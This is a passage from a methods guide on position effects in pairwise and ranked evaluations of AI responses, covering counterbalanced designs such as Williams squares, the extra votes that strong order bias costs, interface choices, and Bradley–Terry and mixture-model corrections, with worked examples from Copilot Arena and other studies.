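A study that already plans to have two raters for each pair can give them opposite orders without adding any comparisons. Otherwise, the second order doubles the work. In a study by Feng and colleagues, graduate researchers took an average of 7.3 minutes for an easy comparison and 10.4 minutes for a hard one. At that speed, a second order for 100 hard pairs would take more than 17 hours. Separating the effect of order from ordinary disagreement between raters takes at least two raters per order, which adds more work.

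Judging each pair in both orders may also improve the individual labels. Chang and colleagues tested AI judges on 729 pairs of images with known human preferences. One judge was right in 65.8% of pairs when asked once in a random order, and in 70.1% when they combined both orders. The judge with the smallest position effect did not improve. People vary more than AI judges from one judgement to the next, so a second human vote would probably help even if position had no effect.

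Showing both orders to the same rater avoids differences of opinion between raters, but the rater may remember her first answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Each annotator saw three pairs again in reverse order, with at least 12 other items in between, or roughly nine minutes at their average pace. The overall rating was the same in 16 of 24 cases and never moved by more than one point. That is reassuring, but remembering their first ratings could have made the annotators more consistent, and without repeats in the original order we can't tell how many of the eight changes were due to the swap.

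A longer delay before raters repeat a task weakens their memory of it but gives them more time to change their minds, as raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often did after three days. The study therefore also needs repeats in the original order, to distinguish these changes from the effects of reordering. For most studies, it is better to collect the main data by showing different orders to different raters, and to use a few delayed repeats to check how consistent individuals are.

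Qiu and colleagues also included pairs of identical responses as an attention check. Annotators gave these the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. In a preference study without a tie option, such pairs would directly measure how much raters favour one position, but researchers could include only a few before raters noticed.

### Ordering three or more responses

Four responses can appear in 24 orders, which is often more than the number of raters per item. A Latin square uses only four orders and puts every response in every slot once. The simplest version moves the first response to the end each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. But B comes straight after A in three of these orders, and A never comes straight after B. If A is usually excellent and makes the next response look worse by contrast, this lowers B's ranking far more than C's or D's.

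A Williams design, named after a 1949 paper by the statistician E. J. Williams, also balances which response follows which. Here is one for four responses:

| Order | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABDC | A | B | D | C | AB, BD, DC |
| BCAD | B | C | A | D | BC, CA, AD |
| CDBA | C | D | B | A | CD, DB, BA |
| DACB | D | A | C | B | DA, AC, CB |

Each slot column contains all four letters, so every response appears in every slot once. Four letters make 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, and the last column lists 12 different pairs, so each response comes immediately after each of the others exactly once.

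This works because the three steps in the first order move different distances through the alphabet, counting A as the letter after D. A to B is one letter, B to D is two, and D to C is three. Each new order replaces every letter with the next one, which leaves these distances unchanged, so each distance occurs once from every starting letter.

All 24 orders would balance more, but they need six times as many raters:

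| | Four Williams orders | All 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Times each response fills each slot | 1 | 6 |
| Times each response comes straight after each other response | 1 | 6 |
| Times each response comes two places after each other response | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Raters needed for one complete set | 4 | 24 |

The third row matters if a response can influence judgements two places later. In the Williams design above, B appears two places after A once, but C never does. For most studies, the benefit of using only four orders outweighs this imbalance.

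Suppose four raters each judge the responses to 40 requests. Each request can use all four orders, one per rater. If the raters also rotate through the orders from one request to the next, each rater sees every order ten times. The researchers should randomly assign the models to the labels A, B, C and D for each request. Otherwise, the model labelled B would follow A only in the second slot, and depending on the rotation, the same rater might always be the one who sees B follow A.

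With an odd number of responses, the design usually needs twice as many orders as responses. For three responses, the square ABC, BCA, CAB puts B directly after A twice but never puts A directly after B. Adding the reversed orders, CBA, ACB and BAC, corrects this but uses all six possible orders. *Ptolemy* (2026), a study of three interfaces for data analysis, used each of the six orders twice with 12 participants. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of people supervising AI agents, used the same kind of design for three types of task. Five responses need ten of the 120 possible orders, and each response then appears in each position twice and directly follows each other response twice.

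The number of orders a study can avoid testing grows quickly as lists get longer. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) varied the order of ten therapeutic approaches in its instructions to AI models, using ten sequences three times each instead of all 3.6 million possible ones. For twelve images in a grid, as in PixelBench, twelve orders would balance which slot each image appears in and which images sit to its left and right, but not which sit above and below it.

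Random shuffling can leave a response never shown in a particular position, which a planned design avoids. In *I-Perceive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked four camera views that different systems had chosen for a robot. The researchers shuffled the views separately for each of three runs and averaged the ranks. With three random shuffles, any one view has a (3/4)³, or 42%, chance of never appearing first. This largely averages out over the 141 tasks, so the comparison between systems is fair, but the ranking for a single task may still depend on the shuffles. Four runs with a Williams design would have shown every view in every position.

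Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, compared a Williams design with random shuffling. They first modelled how AI judges accept or reject items in a sequence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, accepted 73.0% of research proposals after a rejection and 66.6% after an acceptance. They then simulated judges choosing the best of six items. The Williams design picked the best item 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often than random shuffling when the judge treated the first slot differently from the others, but had no advantage when all slots were nearly equivalent.

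A Williams design also gave no consistent gain over random ordering when the analysis accounted for position and the previous rating, so researchers can get much the same benefit from a good analysis of randomly ordered data. The design complicates one common way of calculating margins of error, which is to resample the data many times. Resampling single orders breaks the balance, so researchers have to resample complete sets of orders, and a small study has too few of them. The design is most useful in small studies that will report simple averages. These results come from AI judges, and a similar comparison with human raters would be worth having.

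### Why random order still costs votes

Suppose that model A is stronger than model B by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and that the response in the first slot gets an extra 1.5. With an advantage that large, two equally good responses would split the votes 82 to 18 in favour of the first, about the same as in the early Copilot Arena figures. A's chances of winning are:

In the first slot: 1 / (1 + e^−(0.4 + 1.5)) = 87.0%

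In the last slot: 1 / (1 + e^−(0.4 − 1.5)) = 25.0%

Average: 56.0%

Without the position effect, A would win 59.9% of the time. Random order is fair because A and B get the first slot equally often, so two equally strong models would each still win 50% of the time. But it lowers the stronger model's win rate. The first slot raises A's win rate by 27 points and the last slot lowers it by 35, because it has less room to rise than to fall. A therefore wins 56.0% of the time under random order, which the basic Bradley–Terry formula would convert to a strength gap of 0.24 instead of 0.4.

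A result closer to 50% takes more votes to detect. The number needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level is roughly

N = 7.85 × V / d²

Here d is the distance between A's average win rate and 50%, V is the variance of a single vote if the two models were equal, and 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the standard values for 5% significance and 80% power. A vote that behaves like a coin flip has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so

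No position effect: 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0987² ≈ 200

Random order, ignoring slot: 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.0598² ≈ 550

The study needs almost three times as many votes, even though its order was perfectly fair.

Researchers can recover much of this loss by putting A first in exactly half of the comparisons and analysing the results by slot. They calculate A's win rate in each slot and average the two. Someone who knows the slot can predict a vote much better than a coin flip. With equal models, the first response wins with probability 0.818, so the variance within each slot is 0.818 × 0.182 = 0.149:

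Balanced order, by slot: 7.85 × 0.149 / 0.0598² ≈ 330

*DIAL* (2026), a paper on correcting AI judges, notes that Bradley–Terry models can include display order as an extra term, an idea that goes back to at least 1977. Even with this term, the human evaluation study needs about 60% more votes than it would without the position effect, because analysis can't recover the preferences of people who chose a response for its position.

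The cost depends heavily on the size of the effect:

| First slot's share when models are equal | Stronger model's average win rate | Votes needed, ignoring slot | Votes needed, by slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 200 | 200 |
| 54% | 59.8% | 200 | 200 |
| 70% | 58.3% | 280 | 240 |
| 82% | 56.0% | 550 | 330 |

At 54%, the study needs only about three extra votes, so randomizing the order solves almost the whole problem, but at 82%, the researchers would do better to change the interface. These figures assume that raters vote independently and have the same position bias.

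### Interface choices

Most advice on interfaces rests on indirect evidence, because few studies change one feature of a page and measure the position effect before and after.

Showing both responses together keeps loading speed from deciding which one people read first. On its leaderboard for code edits, Arena holds back the faster model's edit until the slower one is ready. Scale AI streams both responses at once, but one can still finish earlier, so it also adjusts its ranking for loading time. With that adjustment alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from second place to seventh. Showing responses simultaneously doesn't remove position effects, however. Copilot Arena also showed both suggestions together, and the one on top still won most of the votes.

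Selecting either response takes equal effort when the two buttons are the same size and at the same distance, or when the two keys are equally easy to press. The evidence that effort matters comes from the experiments with moving dots, in which a nearer button or a lighter handle changed what people reported seeing. There seems to be no published test with AI responses. If one control has to be easier, the software can assign it to one slot for half of the raters and to the other slot for the rest, and record which version each person had.

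Studies can easily assign labels independently of position. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), design professionals compared AI-made images, videos and web pages that were identified by codenames and placed in random positions. Huang and colleagues instead labelled their four positions A to D, so each label always appeared in the same position. The cola experiment shows that even single letters can influence people, but there is no direct evidence of how much labels matter when people judge AI responses.

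A tie option lets raters who see no difference say so instead of picking a favourite side. *LLMAdBench* offered one, and Scale AI offers "both good" and "both bad". Huang and colleagues didn't allow ties. The Indian workers in the large swap test had a tie option and showed no clear preference for either side, but their study differed from Copilot Arena in too many ways to attribute this to the tie option. A tie option also can't help when a rater stops after the first response, because she never learns that the second is just as good.

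Ties can also hide part of a position effect. If a rater chooses a response when it is on the left but calls a tie when it is on the right, a count of position-decided pairs leaves out her bias toward the left, although the first-slot share still includes it.

Minimum viewing rules are meant to ensure that raters examine both responses. *PANEL* records how long each clip plays, so researchers can identify ratings from people who didn't listen to the end. A timer alone probably does little, since an enforced wait didn't weaken the order effect in the trolley experiment. Raters can also leave a page open without reading it.

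A question about the content is a better check. *LLMAdBench* asked participants which of two versions placed the advertisement earlier, then had them submit the advertisement's text. They had to look at both versions to be sure of the answer. *SIPO* instead discarded answers from annotators who chose the same side in almost every comparison. That rule catches people who ignore the content completely, but someone who picks the left response 60% of the time would pass. Neither paper measures whether its checks reduced position effects.

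### Separate ratings instead of comparisons

If raters score each response separately, there is no left or right position to influence them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether this makes the data worse. They used 720 conversations, each with two AI responses, and recruited 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The annotators scored single responses from 1 to 5 in one task, and in the other they chose between the two responses or said that neither was better. The same people did both tasks at different times, with the items reshuffled, and two people judged each item.

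Dsouza and Kovatchev found that annotators agreed with each other about as much when they scored responses separately as when they compared them. Chance-corrected agreement between two annotators was 0.48 for the scores and 0.43 for strength of preference. When the scores were converted into preferences, agreement was 0.38, compared with 0.40 for direct choices. But an annotator's scores implied the same verdict as their own direct choice, whether a preference or a tie, only 60% of the time.

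AI judges show a similar gap, and it widens when the responses are close in quality. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5 Chat's scores matched its pairwise verdicts in 78% of easy cases and 42% of hard ones. Replacing comparisons with scores may change what a study measures, so avoiding a small position effect is not a good enough reason to do it.

Scoring each response alone can also help check whether a preference in comparisons is a position effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred Response A in 43% of comparisons and Response B in 37%. The A responses also did better when people scored them alone, with 23% getting the top score compared with 16% of the B responses. The researchers conclude that the preference for A came from quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* couldn't use its scores for this check because its annotators saw both responses while scoring.

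The check is convincing about the direction of the tilt but less so about its size. Better scores for A could account for all of the six-point gap or only part of it. Finding out would require comparing A's actual wins with the number predicted from the separate scores. Order can affect separate scores too, including through carryover from the previous item and caution at the start of a session, so single responses also need to be shown in random order.

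Studies that ask people both to score responses and to choose between them work best when the scores come first. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) had ten volunteers rate the two charts in each pair one after the other, then see them side by side and choose one or neither. Volunteers therefore had to look at each chart before comparing them, and each pair took about two and a half minutes on average. But they may have felt bound by their earlier ratings when they chose, and the chart they rated first could have had an advantage in both stages.

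Hopkins and colleagues had raters compare the outputs in pairs and see the resulting ranking before giving scores. If position influenced the choices, it could also have influenced the scores, so the scores aren't an independent check.

### What to report

Randomising the order of responses protects a study's ranking from position effects, but readers can learn about those effects only if the researchers record the order. Hopkins and colleagues randomised positions and released 3,174 pairwise choices. According to their description, the file lists the two models, the winner and the evaluator's main skill, but not the position of each response. If it included positions, anyone could calculate how often evaluators chose the response shown first, to within about two percentage points.

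A useful report would include:

- How the study assigned the order, and whether every rater and item got a new draw.
- The slot of each response in the released data, along with its label, the rater's anonymous ID and the place of the task in the session.
- The first-slot share, with the number of wins for each slot, the number of ties and the number of raters.
- Each model's results in each slot, so that readers can see whether the ranking changes.

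## How can position be corrected for once the judgements are in?

Researchers can correct for position after collecting the votes if the study recorded where each response appeared. They have to assume something about how position affected the votes, and different assumptions can fit the same votes equally well but lead to different corrections.

### Adding a first-slot term

The standard correction adds one number to the Bradley–Terry model. If response i is in the first slot and response j is in the last, then

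Log-odds that i wins = (βᵢ − βⱼ) + b

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The first-slot term, b, is zero if raters ignore position and positive if they favour the first slot. In the earlier examples, b was 0.16 for a 54% first-slot share and 1.5 for an 82% share.

Davidson and Beaver proposed this model in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write it so that being first multiplies a competitor's odds of winning by a constant, e^b. They mention taste tests, where people may prefer a sample because they tried it first, and sport, where the home team has an advantage. Fitting the model means adjusting the strengths and b until the expected wins match the actual wins, both for each competitor and for the first slot.

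Adding a position term takes little extra work. The free R package BradleyTerry2, described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), has a built-in option for an order or "home advantage" effect. Even so, some leaderboards based on human votes leave the term out. For Copilot Arena, Chi and colleagues code each vote as +1 for the model on top and −1 for the model below, then fit a logistic regression without the intercept that would capture the effect of being on top. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) also omit a position term when they rank 12 AI models on data analysis from 2,038 votes. They include one only in a separate analysis of which features make users prefer a report.

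Leaderboards do add other terms in the same way. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, from the group behind Chatbot Arena, describes a regression with terms for differences in length, headers, bold text and lists:

Log-odds that i wins = (βᵢ − βⱼ) + c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two responses on one feature, and each c is the effect of that feature on votes. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no other coefficient exceeded 0.031. With all four terms included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

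LMSYS warns that length may correlate with quality, for example when a response explains its reasoning step by step, so adjusting for length could remove some of the credit a model deserves. A first-slot term avoids this problem when the order is random, because the slot is then unrelated to quality.

### What random order leaves uncorrected

As the earlier vote calculations showed, a strong position effect makes models look more alike than they are even in random order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, work out by how much, if the analysis leaves out the first-slot term. For two responses of nearly equal quality,

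Estimated gap ≈ true gap × (1 − D²)

Here D is the first slot's share of votes minus the last slot's share when the responses are equally good.

| First slot's share when responses are equal | D | Part of the true gap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.08 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.40 | 84% |
| 82% | 0.64 | 59% |
| 86% | 0.72 | 48% |

The 82% row matches the earlier example, in which a true gap of 0.4 looked like 0.24. Liu and colleagues tested the formula on AI judges, and the shrinkage they observed closely matched the prediction.

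Averaging over both orders shrinks large gaps by a smaller proportion than small ones. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the ranking would stay the same. With a first-slot term of 1.5, a true gap of 2 looks like 1.37 after averaging, while a gap of 4 looks like 3.18. Two gaps of 2 should add up to a gap of 4, but 3.18 is more than twice 1.37, so the averaged votes no longer follow the rule that gaps add up. *DIAL* makes the general point that a single set of strengths usually cannot reproduce votes averaged over both orders, so it is better to estimate the position effect than to average it away.

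The shrinkage also matters when some raters favour one position more strongly than others do. Liu and colleagues describe an AI judge that chose the first response in more than 99% of its judgements on swapped pairs. When the model had no position term, this judge ranked 17th of 18 for sensitivity to quality. Researchers who drop human raters for seeming insensitive to quality could similarly mistake a strong position preference for an inability to recognise good responses.

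### Correcting two Copilot Arena results by hand

Arena's early figures for Copilot Arena are detailed enough to calculate the correction by hand. A model's log-odds of winning are its strength gap plus b when it is on top, and its strength gap minus b when it is at the bottom. So

b = (log-odds on top − log-odds at the bottom) / 2

Strength gap = (log-odds on top + log-odds at the bottom) / 2

Claude 3.5 Sonnet won 86.7% of its comparisons when it was on top and 23.4% when it was at the bottom. The log-odds are 1.87 and −1.19, so the position effect b is 1.53 and the strength gap is 0.34. Without any position effect, a gap of 0.34 corresponds to a win rate of about 58.5%, compared with 55.1% from simply averaging the two win rates.

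Gemini Flash won 85% of the time on top and 12.8% of the time at the bottom, which gives log-odds of 1.73 and −1.92. Its first-slot term is 1.83, its strength gap is −0.09, and its corrected win rate is 47.7%, compared with a plain average of 48.9%. The correction moves both models away from 50%, as the shrinkage formula predicts.

The two first-slot terms should be the same if b is constant, and chance would rarely produce a difference as large as 0.3. Researchers can allow for this difference by giving every model its own first-slot term. Butler and Whelan do this by treating each competitor as two separate competitors, one at home and one away. This makes the fit more flexible, but it gives each AI model two strengths, and the researchers have to decide how to combine them.

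Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, instead proposes a model in which the order effect can depend on strength. The model allows for larger order effects among stronger players, and he demonstrates it on results from the US Chess Open. Of the two coding models, the weaker one, Gemini Flash, had the larger term. This is the opposite pattern, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

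### When some votes ignore the content

The first-slot term treats position as an influence on every vote. In a mixture model, position completely decides some votes and has no effect on the rest. This has the same form as the earlier stopping model. If t is the share of votes that always go to the top slot, and q is the model's win rate among the other votes, the model wins t + (1 − t)q of its comparisons on top and (1 − t)q at the bottom, so t is the difference between the two rates. For Sonnet, t is 86.7 − 23.4, or about 63%. The other 37% of votes produced all of its wins at the bottom, so q is 23.4 / 36.7, or 64%. For Gemini Flash, t is 72% and q is 46%.

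If the two models faced equally strong rivals, we can also calculate Sonnet's lead on the Elo scale:

| Method | Sonnet's win rate | Gemini Flash's win rate | Sonnet's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the two slots | 55.1% | 48.9% | 43 points |
| First-slot term | 58.5% | 47.7% | 76 points |
| Mixture | 63.8% | 46.0% | 126 points |

Sonnet is ahead by every method, but its lead is almost three times as large with the mixture as with the plain average. Each model has two observed win rates and each correction has two unknowns, so both corrections reproduce the data exactly, and we can't use the fit to decide which is right. They give different estimates of what would have happened without the position effect, and we have no observations to check those estimates against.

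Pairs with a large quality difference could help settle the matter. Suppose that the top slot gets 82% of votes when two responses are equal, and that one response would win 90% of careful comparisons:

| Assumption | Better response wins on top | Better response wins at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| First-slot term | 98% | 66% |
| Mixture | 96% | 32% |

A slight preference for the top suggestion will rarely lead people to choose a much worse response, but people who never look at the bottom suggestion will miss it however good it is. Arena's early report describes GPT-4o-mini as much worse than the other models, so the votes in which it was on top would be a good place to check whether people are skipping the bottom suggestion.

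The timing data favour the mixture, since they fit the stopping model. But a mixture with a constant t doesn't fit either, because chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 63% and 72%. The right model may combine the mixture and the nudge.

The hand calculations also don't account for which opponents each model faced. Arena's early report describes the pairings as random, but Chi and colleagues later describe a sampling rule that favoured pairs with short waits and cut the median delay from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Under that rule, fast models meet each other more often. Because the order was random, each model had similar opponents whether it was on top or at the bottom, so the rule should affect the estimates of strength more than the estimates of the position effect. A regression on the individual votes could both account for the opponents and estimate the position effect.

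### Finding the raters who follow position

With enough votes from each person, a mixture model can also estimate who is following position. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, give each worker k a probability gₖ of judging the content:

P(i wins) = gₖ × P(i wins on content) + (1 − gₖ) × P(i wins on irrelevant features)

The irrelevant features can include the slot, the background design or anything else that shouldn't affect the answer. Workers differ in how strongly they react to each. This approach keeps the useful votes of a worker who votes by position only when tired or confused, whereas removing biased workers would discard them.

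Bugakova and colleagues tested their method on 13,856 judgements by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read. It stayed accurate as they added more simulated workers who always chose passage A, while the other methods became less accurate. It was also the most accurate before they added any, which suggests that some of the real workers favoured a position.

This test suits the method because a worker who always chooses A is the kind of worker a mixture model assumes. The results were less clear in a comparison of search engines where half of the simulated workers always chose the left side and the other half always chose one company's results. An older method that doesn't model these biases looked more stable in that comparison.

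Copilot Arena's users cast about seven votes each on average, too few for the method to classify most of them reliably. A programmer who chose the top suggestion all seven times might never read the bottom one, or the top one might have happened to be better each time.

### Correcting scores from a fixed order

The MIT study *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* is a rare attempt to correct human ratings of AI output for position after collecting them. The researchers wanted to know how quickly AI success falls as work tasks get longer. They created written examples of more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list and collected responses from 41 AI models. For each example, a worker with experience in the occupation estimated how long the task would take a person and rated five responses from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits. The researchers didn't tell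 the workers that AI had written the responses.

Ratings collected before 4 February 2026 used a fixed order, and later ones used a random order. For each wave, the researchers fitted

Log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

The slope, β, is the change in the log-odds when a task takes ten times as long. The last two columns below convert the published estimates into success rates, with task length in minutes:

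| Ratings | Number | α | β | Success at 10 minutes | Success at 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12,640 | 1.175 | −0.361 | 69% | 52% |
| Random order | 48,205 | 0.971 | −0.243 | 67% | 56% |
| All, unadjusted | 60,845 | 1.017 | −0.269 | 68% | 55% |
| All, adjusted | 60,845 | 0.973 | −0.263 | 67% | 55% |

The gap between the two waves' slopes is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A simple position effect can't easily explain it either, because each worker rated a response in every slot, so a constant bonus for the first slot would raise the scores of short and long tasks equally. Position could change the slope only if its effect depended on task length, for example if workers lost patience by the fifth response on long, complicated tasks but not on short ones.

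To adjust the early ratings, the researchers first estimated the average rating in each slot for each wave:

Rating = α + β(random wave) + γₖ(slot k) + δₖ(slot k in the random wave)

These α and β are different from the ones in the success formula. Here β is the general difference between the waves, γₖ is the slot pattern in the fixed wave, and δₖ is the change in that pattern in the random wave. The researchers then adjusted each rating from the fixed wave. The printed formula is

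Adjusted rating = rating + β + γₖ

That formula doesn't estimate what the ratings would have been in random order, which is its stated aim. Suppose the first slot averages 7.0 in the fixed wave and 7.1 in the random wave, and the fifth slot averages 6.6 and 6.9. Then β is 0.1, γ₅ is −0.4 and δ₅ is 0.2. The printed formula raises the first slot's fixed-wave average to 7.1 but lowers the fifth slot's to 6.3, which doubles the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.8. Adding δ₅ instead of γ₅ gives 6.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 6.9, the fifth slot's average in the random wave. This may be only a misprint, and the researchers may have used the right formula in their calculations.

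Even with δₖ, the adjustment could remove real differences in quality. The researchers sorted their models into five groups for sampling: big, medium, small, old and "wild cards". Suppose each worker saw one model from each group, and the fixed order always put the old model last. The fifth slot's low average in the fixed wave would then reflect both its position and the weakness of old models. In the random wave, every slot would hold a mix of all the groups, so matching the two averages would raise old models' scores too much. Adding a term to the regression for the model that wrote each response would reduce this problem.

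The cut-off at 7 also creates a difficulty. Because the original ratings are whole numbers, lowering a slot's ratings by even 0.1 turns every 7 from a success into a failure, while raising them by less than one point changes nothing. About 10% of all ratings were exactly 7, so a tiny downward adjustment could lower a slot's success rate by around 10 points. Adding the slot terms directly to the formula for success would be better.

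The adjustment moved the overall slope less than a quarter of the way to the slope from the random wave. This is unsurprising because a constant for each slot can't remove an effect that depends on task length.

The mix of jobs could also have changed between the waves, because the workers chose tasks from lists for their own occupations. The slope was −0.34 for architecture and engineering but −0.06 for healthcare practitioners. A larger share of engineering tasks in the early wave could therefore have made that wave's slope steeper without any position effect. Comparing the waves within each type of job would test this.

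The problem hardly affects the study's main conclusion that AI success falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Both slopes are much flatter than the −1.08 that the researchers cite from an earlier study, mostly of software tasks. The 48,205 ratings in random order are enough on their own for a more exact estimate, and they need no correction.

### Weighting choices by the chance of being read

Search engines often can't show results in random order, so researchers have developed corrections based on the chance that a person examines each result. The simplest weights each click by 1/E, where E is that chance. Suppose 100 people are shown two equally relevant results. Everyone examines the first and 40 people examine the second, and half of those who examine a result click it. The first result gets 50 clicks and the second gets 20. Weighting each click on the second result by 1/0.4, or 2.5,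 raises its total to 50.

The price is more noise, because a click on a result that only 5% of people examine counts 20 times, so a few accidental clicks can change the outcome. Weighting also can't remove the extra clicks that come from trust in the ranking. The earlier click formula allows for these, and solving it for R, the chance that a result is relevant, gives

R = (click rate − E × f) / (E × (h − f))

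As before, h and f are the chances that people judge relevant and irrelevant results to be relevant. The correction has to subtract the undeserved clicks before it divides. In the earlier example, everyone examined both results, h was 0.9, and f was 0.4 in first place and 0.1 in second. Subtracting f and dividing by h − f turns the click rates of 65% and 50% into (0.65 − 0.4) / 0.5 and (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.8, which both equal 50%.

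Forced votes between AI responses also need the subtraction, even if raters place no special trust in the first slot. A rater who doesn't read the second response still gives the first one a win, whereas a search result that nobody examines gets no click. The mixture calculation for Sonnet corrects for these automatic wins. When Sonnet is on top, we subtract the 63.3% of votes that go to the top slot automatically and divide by the remaining 36.7%, which gives 64%. When Sonnet is at the bottom, there is nothing to subtract, and dividing its 23.4% of votes by 36.7% gives the same answer.

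Both corrections depend on good estimates of what people read. Eye or mouse tracking can provide these, and so can an experiment that swaps the responses at random.

### Rankings of three or more responses

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With a term bₛ for each slot s, the chance that response i is the next choice is

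P(i is next) = e^(βᵢ + bₛ) / (sum of the same quantity for every remaining response)

If four responses are equally good and the first slot has a term of 0.5 while the others have zero, the response in the first slot is ranked best about 35% of the time (e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, and 1.65 / 4.65 ≈ 0.35). Each of the others is ranked best about 22% of the time. With only two responses, the formula is again Bradley–Terry with a first-slot term.

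Only differences between slots matter, so four slots need three extra numbers and PixelBench's twelve slots would need eleven. Researchers could use fewer by assuming that the effect changes steadily from one end of the page to the other. They also have to decide whether position has the same influence throughout the ranking. A rater may examine every candidate for first place but leave the weakest responses where they started, which would make position matter more towards the bottom of the ranking.

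Raters may also want to rank two responses as tied. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) extends an earlier model of ties in pairs to choices among several items. For pairs, Butler and Whelan note that counting a tie as half a win for each side can work well if the goal is only to estimate strengths. This is riskier when estimating the position effect, because a tie can also come from a rater whose preference for one slot cancels out her preference for the better response.

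### Training on votes that position has influenced

Developers who train an AI model to compare two responses can show it each pair in both orders, with the same response marked as the winner. This stops the model from learning that the first response tends to win, but it doesn't correct the human votes. If a rater chose a worse response because it was shown first, the model learns the wrong answer in both orders.

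A reward model usually scores each response separately, with no information about its position, so swapping the order doesn't change the scores. Its training data can still contain votes decided by position. If the order was random, these votes mostly add noise and make the differences between scores too small, as they do on a leaderboard.

One possible correction is to include the first-slot term during training and drop it afterwards:

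Log-odds that the first response wins = score of first − score of last + b

This changes how much each vote affects the reward model. Suppose that b is 1.5 and the model currently gives two responses the same score. The top response is then expected to win 82% of the time, so a win for it changes the scores only a little, while a win for the bottom response changes them about 4.5 times as much. If the mixture model is closer to the truth, this adjustment is still imperfect, because a vote for the top response might contain no information about quality.

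Developers can correct for position only if the data record where each response was originally shown. Many preference datasets list only a "chosen" and a "rejected" response. Liu and colleagues point out that moving the preferred response into a fixed place erases the information needed to measure a position effect.

### When no correction is possible

If each model always appears in the same slot, the votes can't show how much of a model's advantage comes from position. In the earlier example of a careless study, X was always on the left and won 540 of 1,000 comparisons, so the votes show only that

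(strength of X − strength of Y) + b = 0.16

Any combination of strength difference and position effect that adds up to 0.16 fits the votes equally well, including combinations in which Y is stronger. A researcher can only state how large a position effect would reverse the result. Here, X is ahead only if raters would choose the left response less than 54% of the time when the two were equally good.

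*DIAL* gives an exact rule for when model strengths can be separated from position effects. The comparisons have to connect all the models, and the position effects around at least one loop of comparisons must not cancel out. The simplest such loop is one pair of models shown in both orders. If the only comparisons are X on the left against Y and Y on the left against Z, there is no loop, so strengths and position can't be separated even though Y has appeared in both slots.

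Adding a comparison with X on the left against Z completes a loop among the three models. Suppose the log-odds for the left-hand model are 0.5 for X against Y, 0.5 for Y against Z and 0.8 for X against Z. Without a position effect, the first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 1.0. Each observed number includes the position effect, b, once, so the sum of the first two includes it twice, and b must be 0.2. Subtracting b from each number gives true gaps of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6.

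That calculation works only if gaps add up, and in real votes they don't always. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues analysed, the result between the two Llama 3 models differed from the prediction by 0.19 in log-odds. A discrepancy of that size in one of the three comparisons would change the estimate of b by 0.19, almost as much as the whole position effect in this example. Showing the same pair in both orders avoids this problem.

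A correction can also fail if the votes are too one-sided. If the response in the first slot won every vote, the best-fitting first-slot term would be infinite and the responses' estimated strengths could take any values. Butler and Whelan describe how to detect such cases before fitting the model, since software may otherwise run for a long time without reaching an answer.

When every comparison showed the responses in the same order, separate scores from other people can help, but the most direct remedy is to collect comparisons in the reverse order. Suppose 1,000 new comparisons put Y on the left and X wins 440 of them, which gives log-odds of −0.24. Combined with the original log-odds of 0.16, this gives a first-slot term of 0.20 and a strength gap of −0.04, so X's apparent lead came from its position. The calculation assumes that the new raters have the same position effect as the original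 ones, so the new raters should come from the same source and use the same page.
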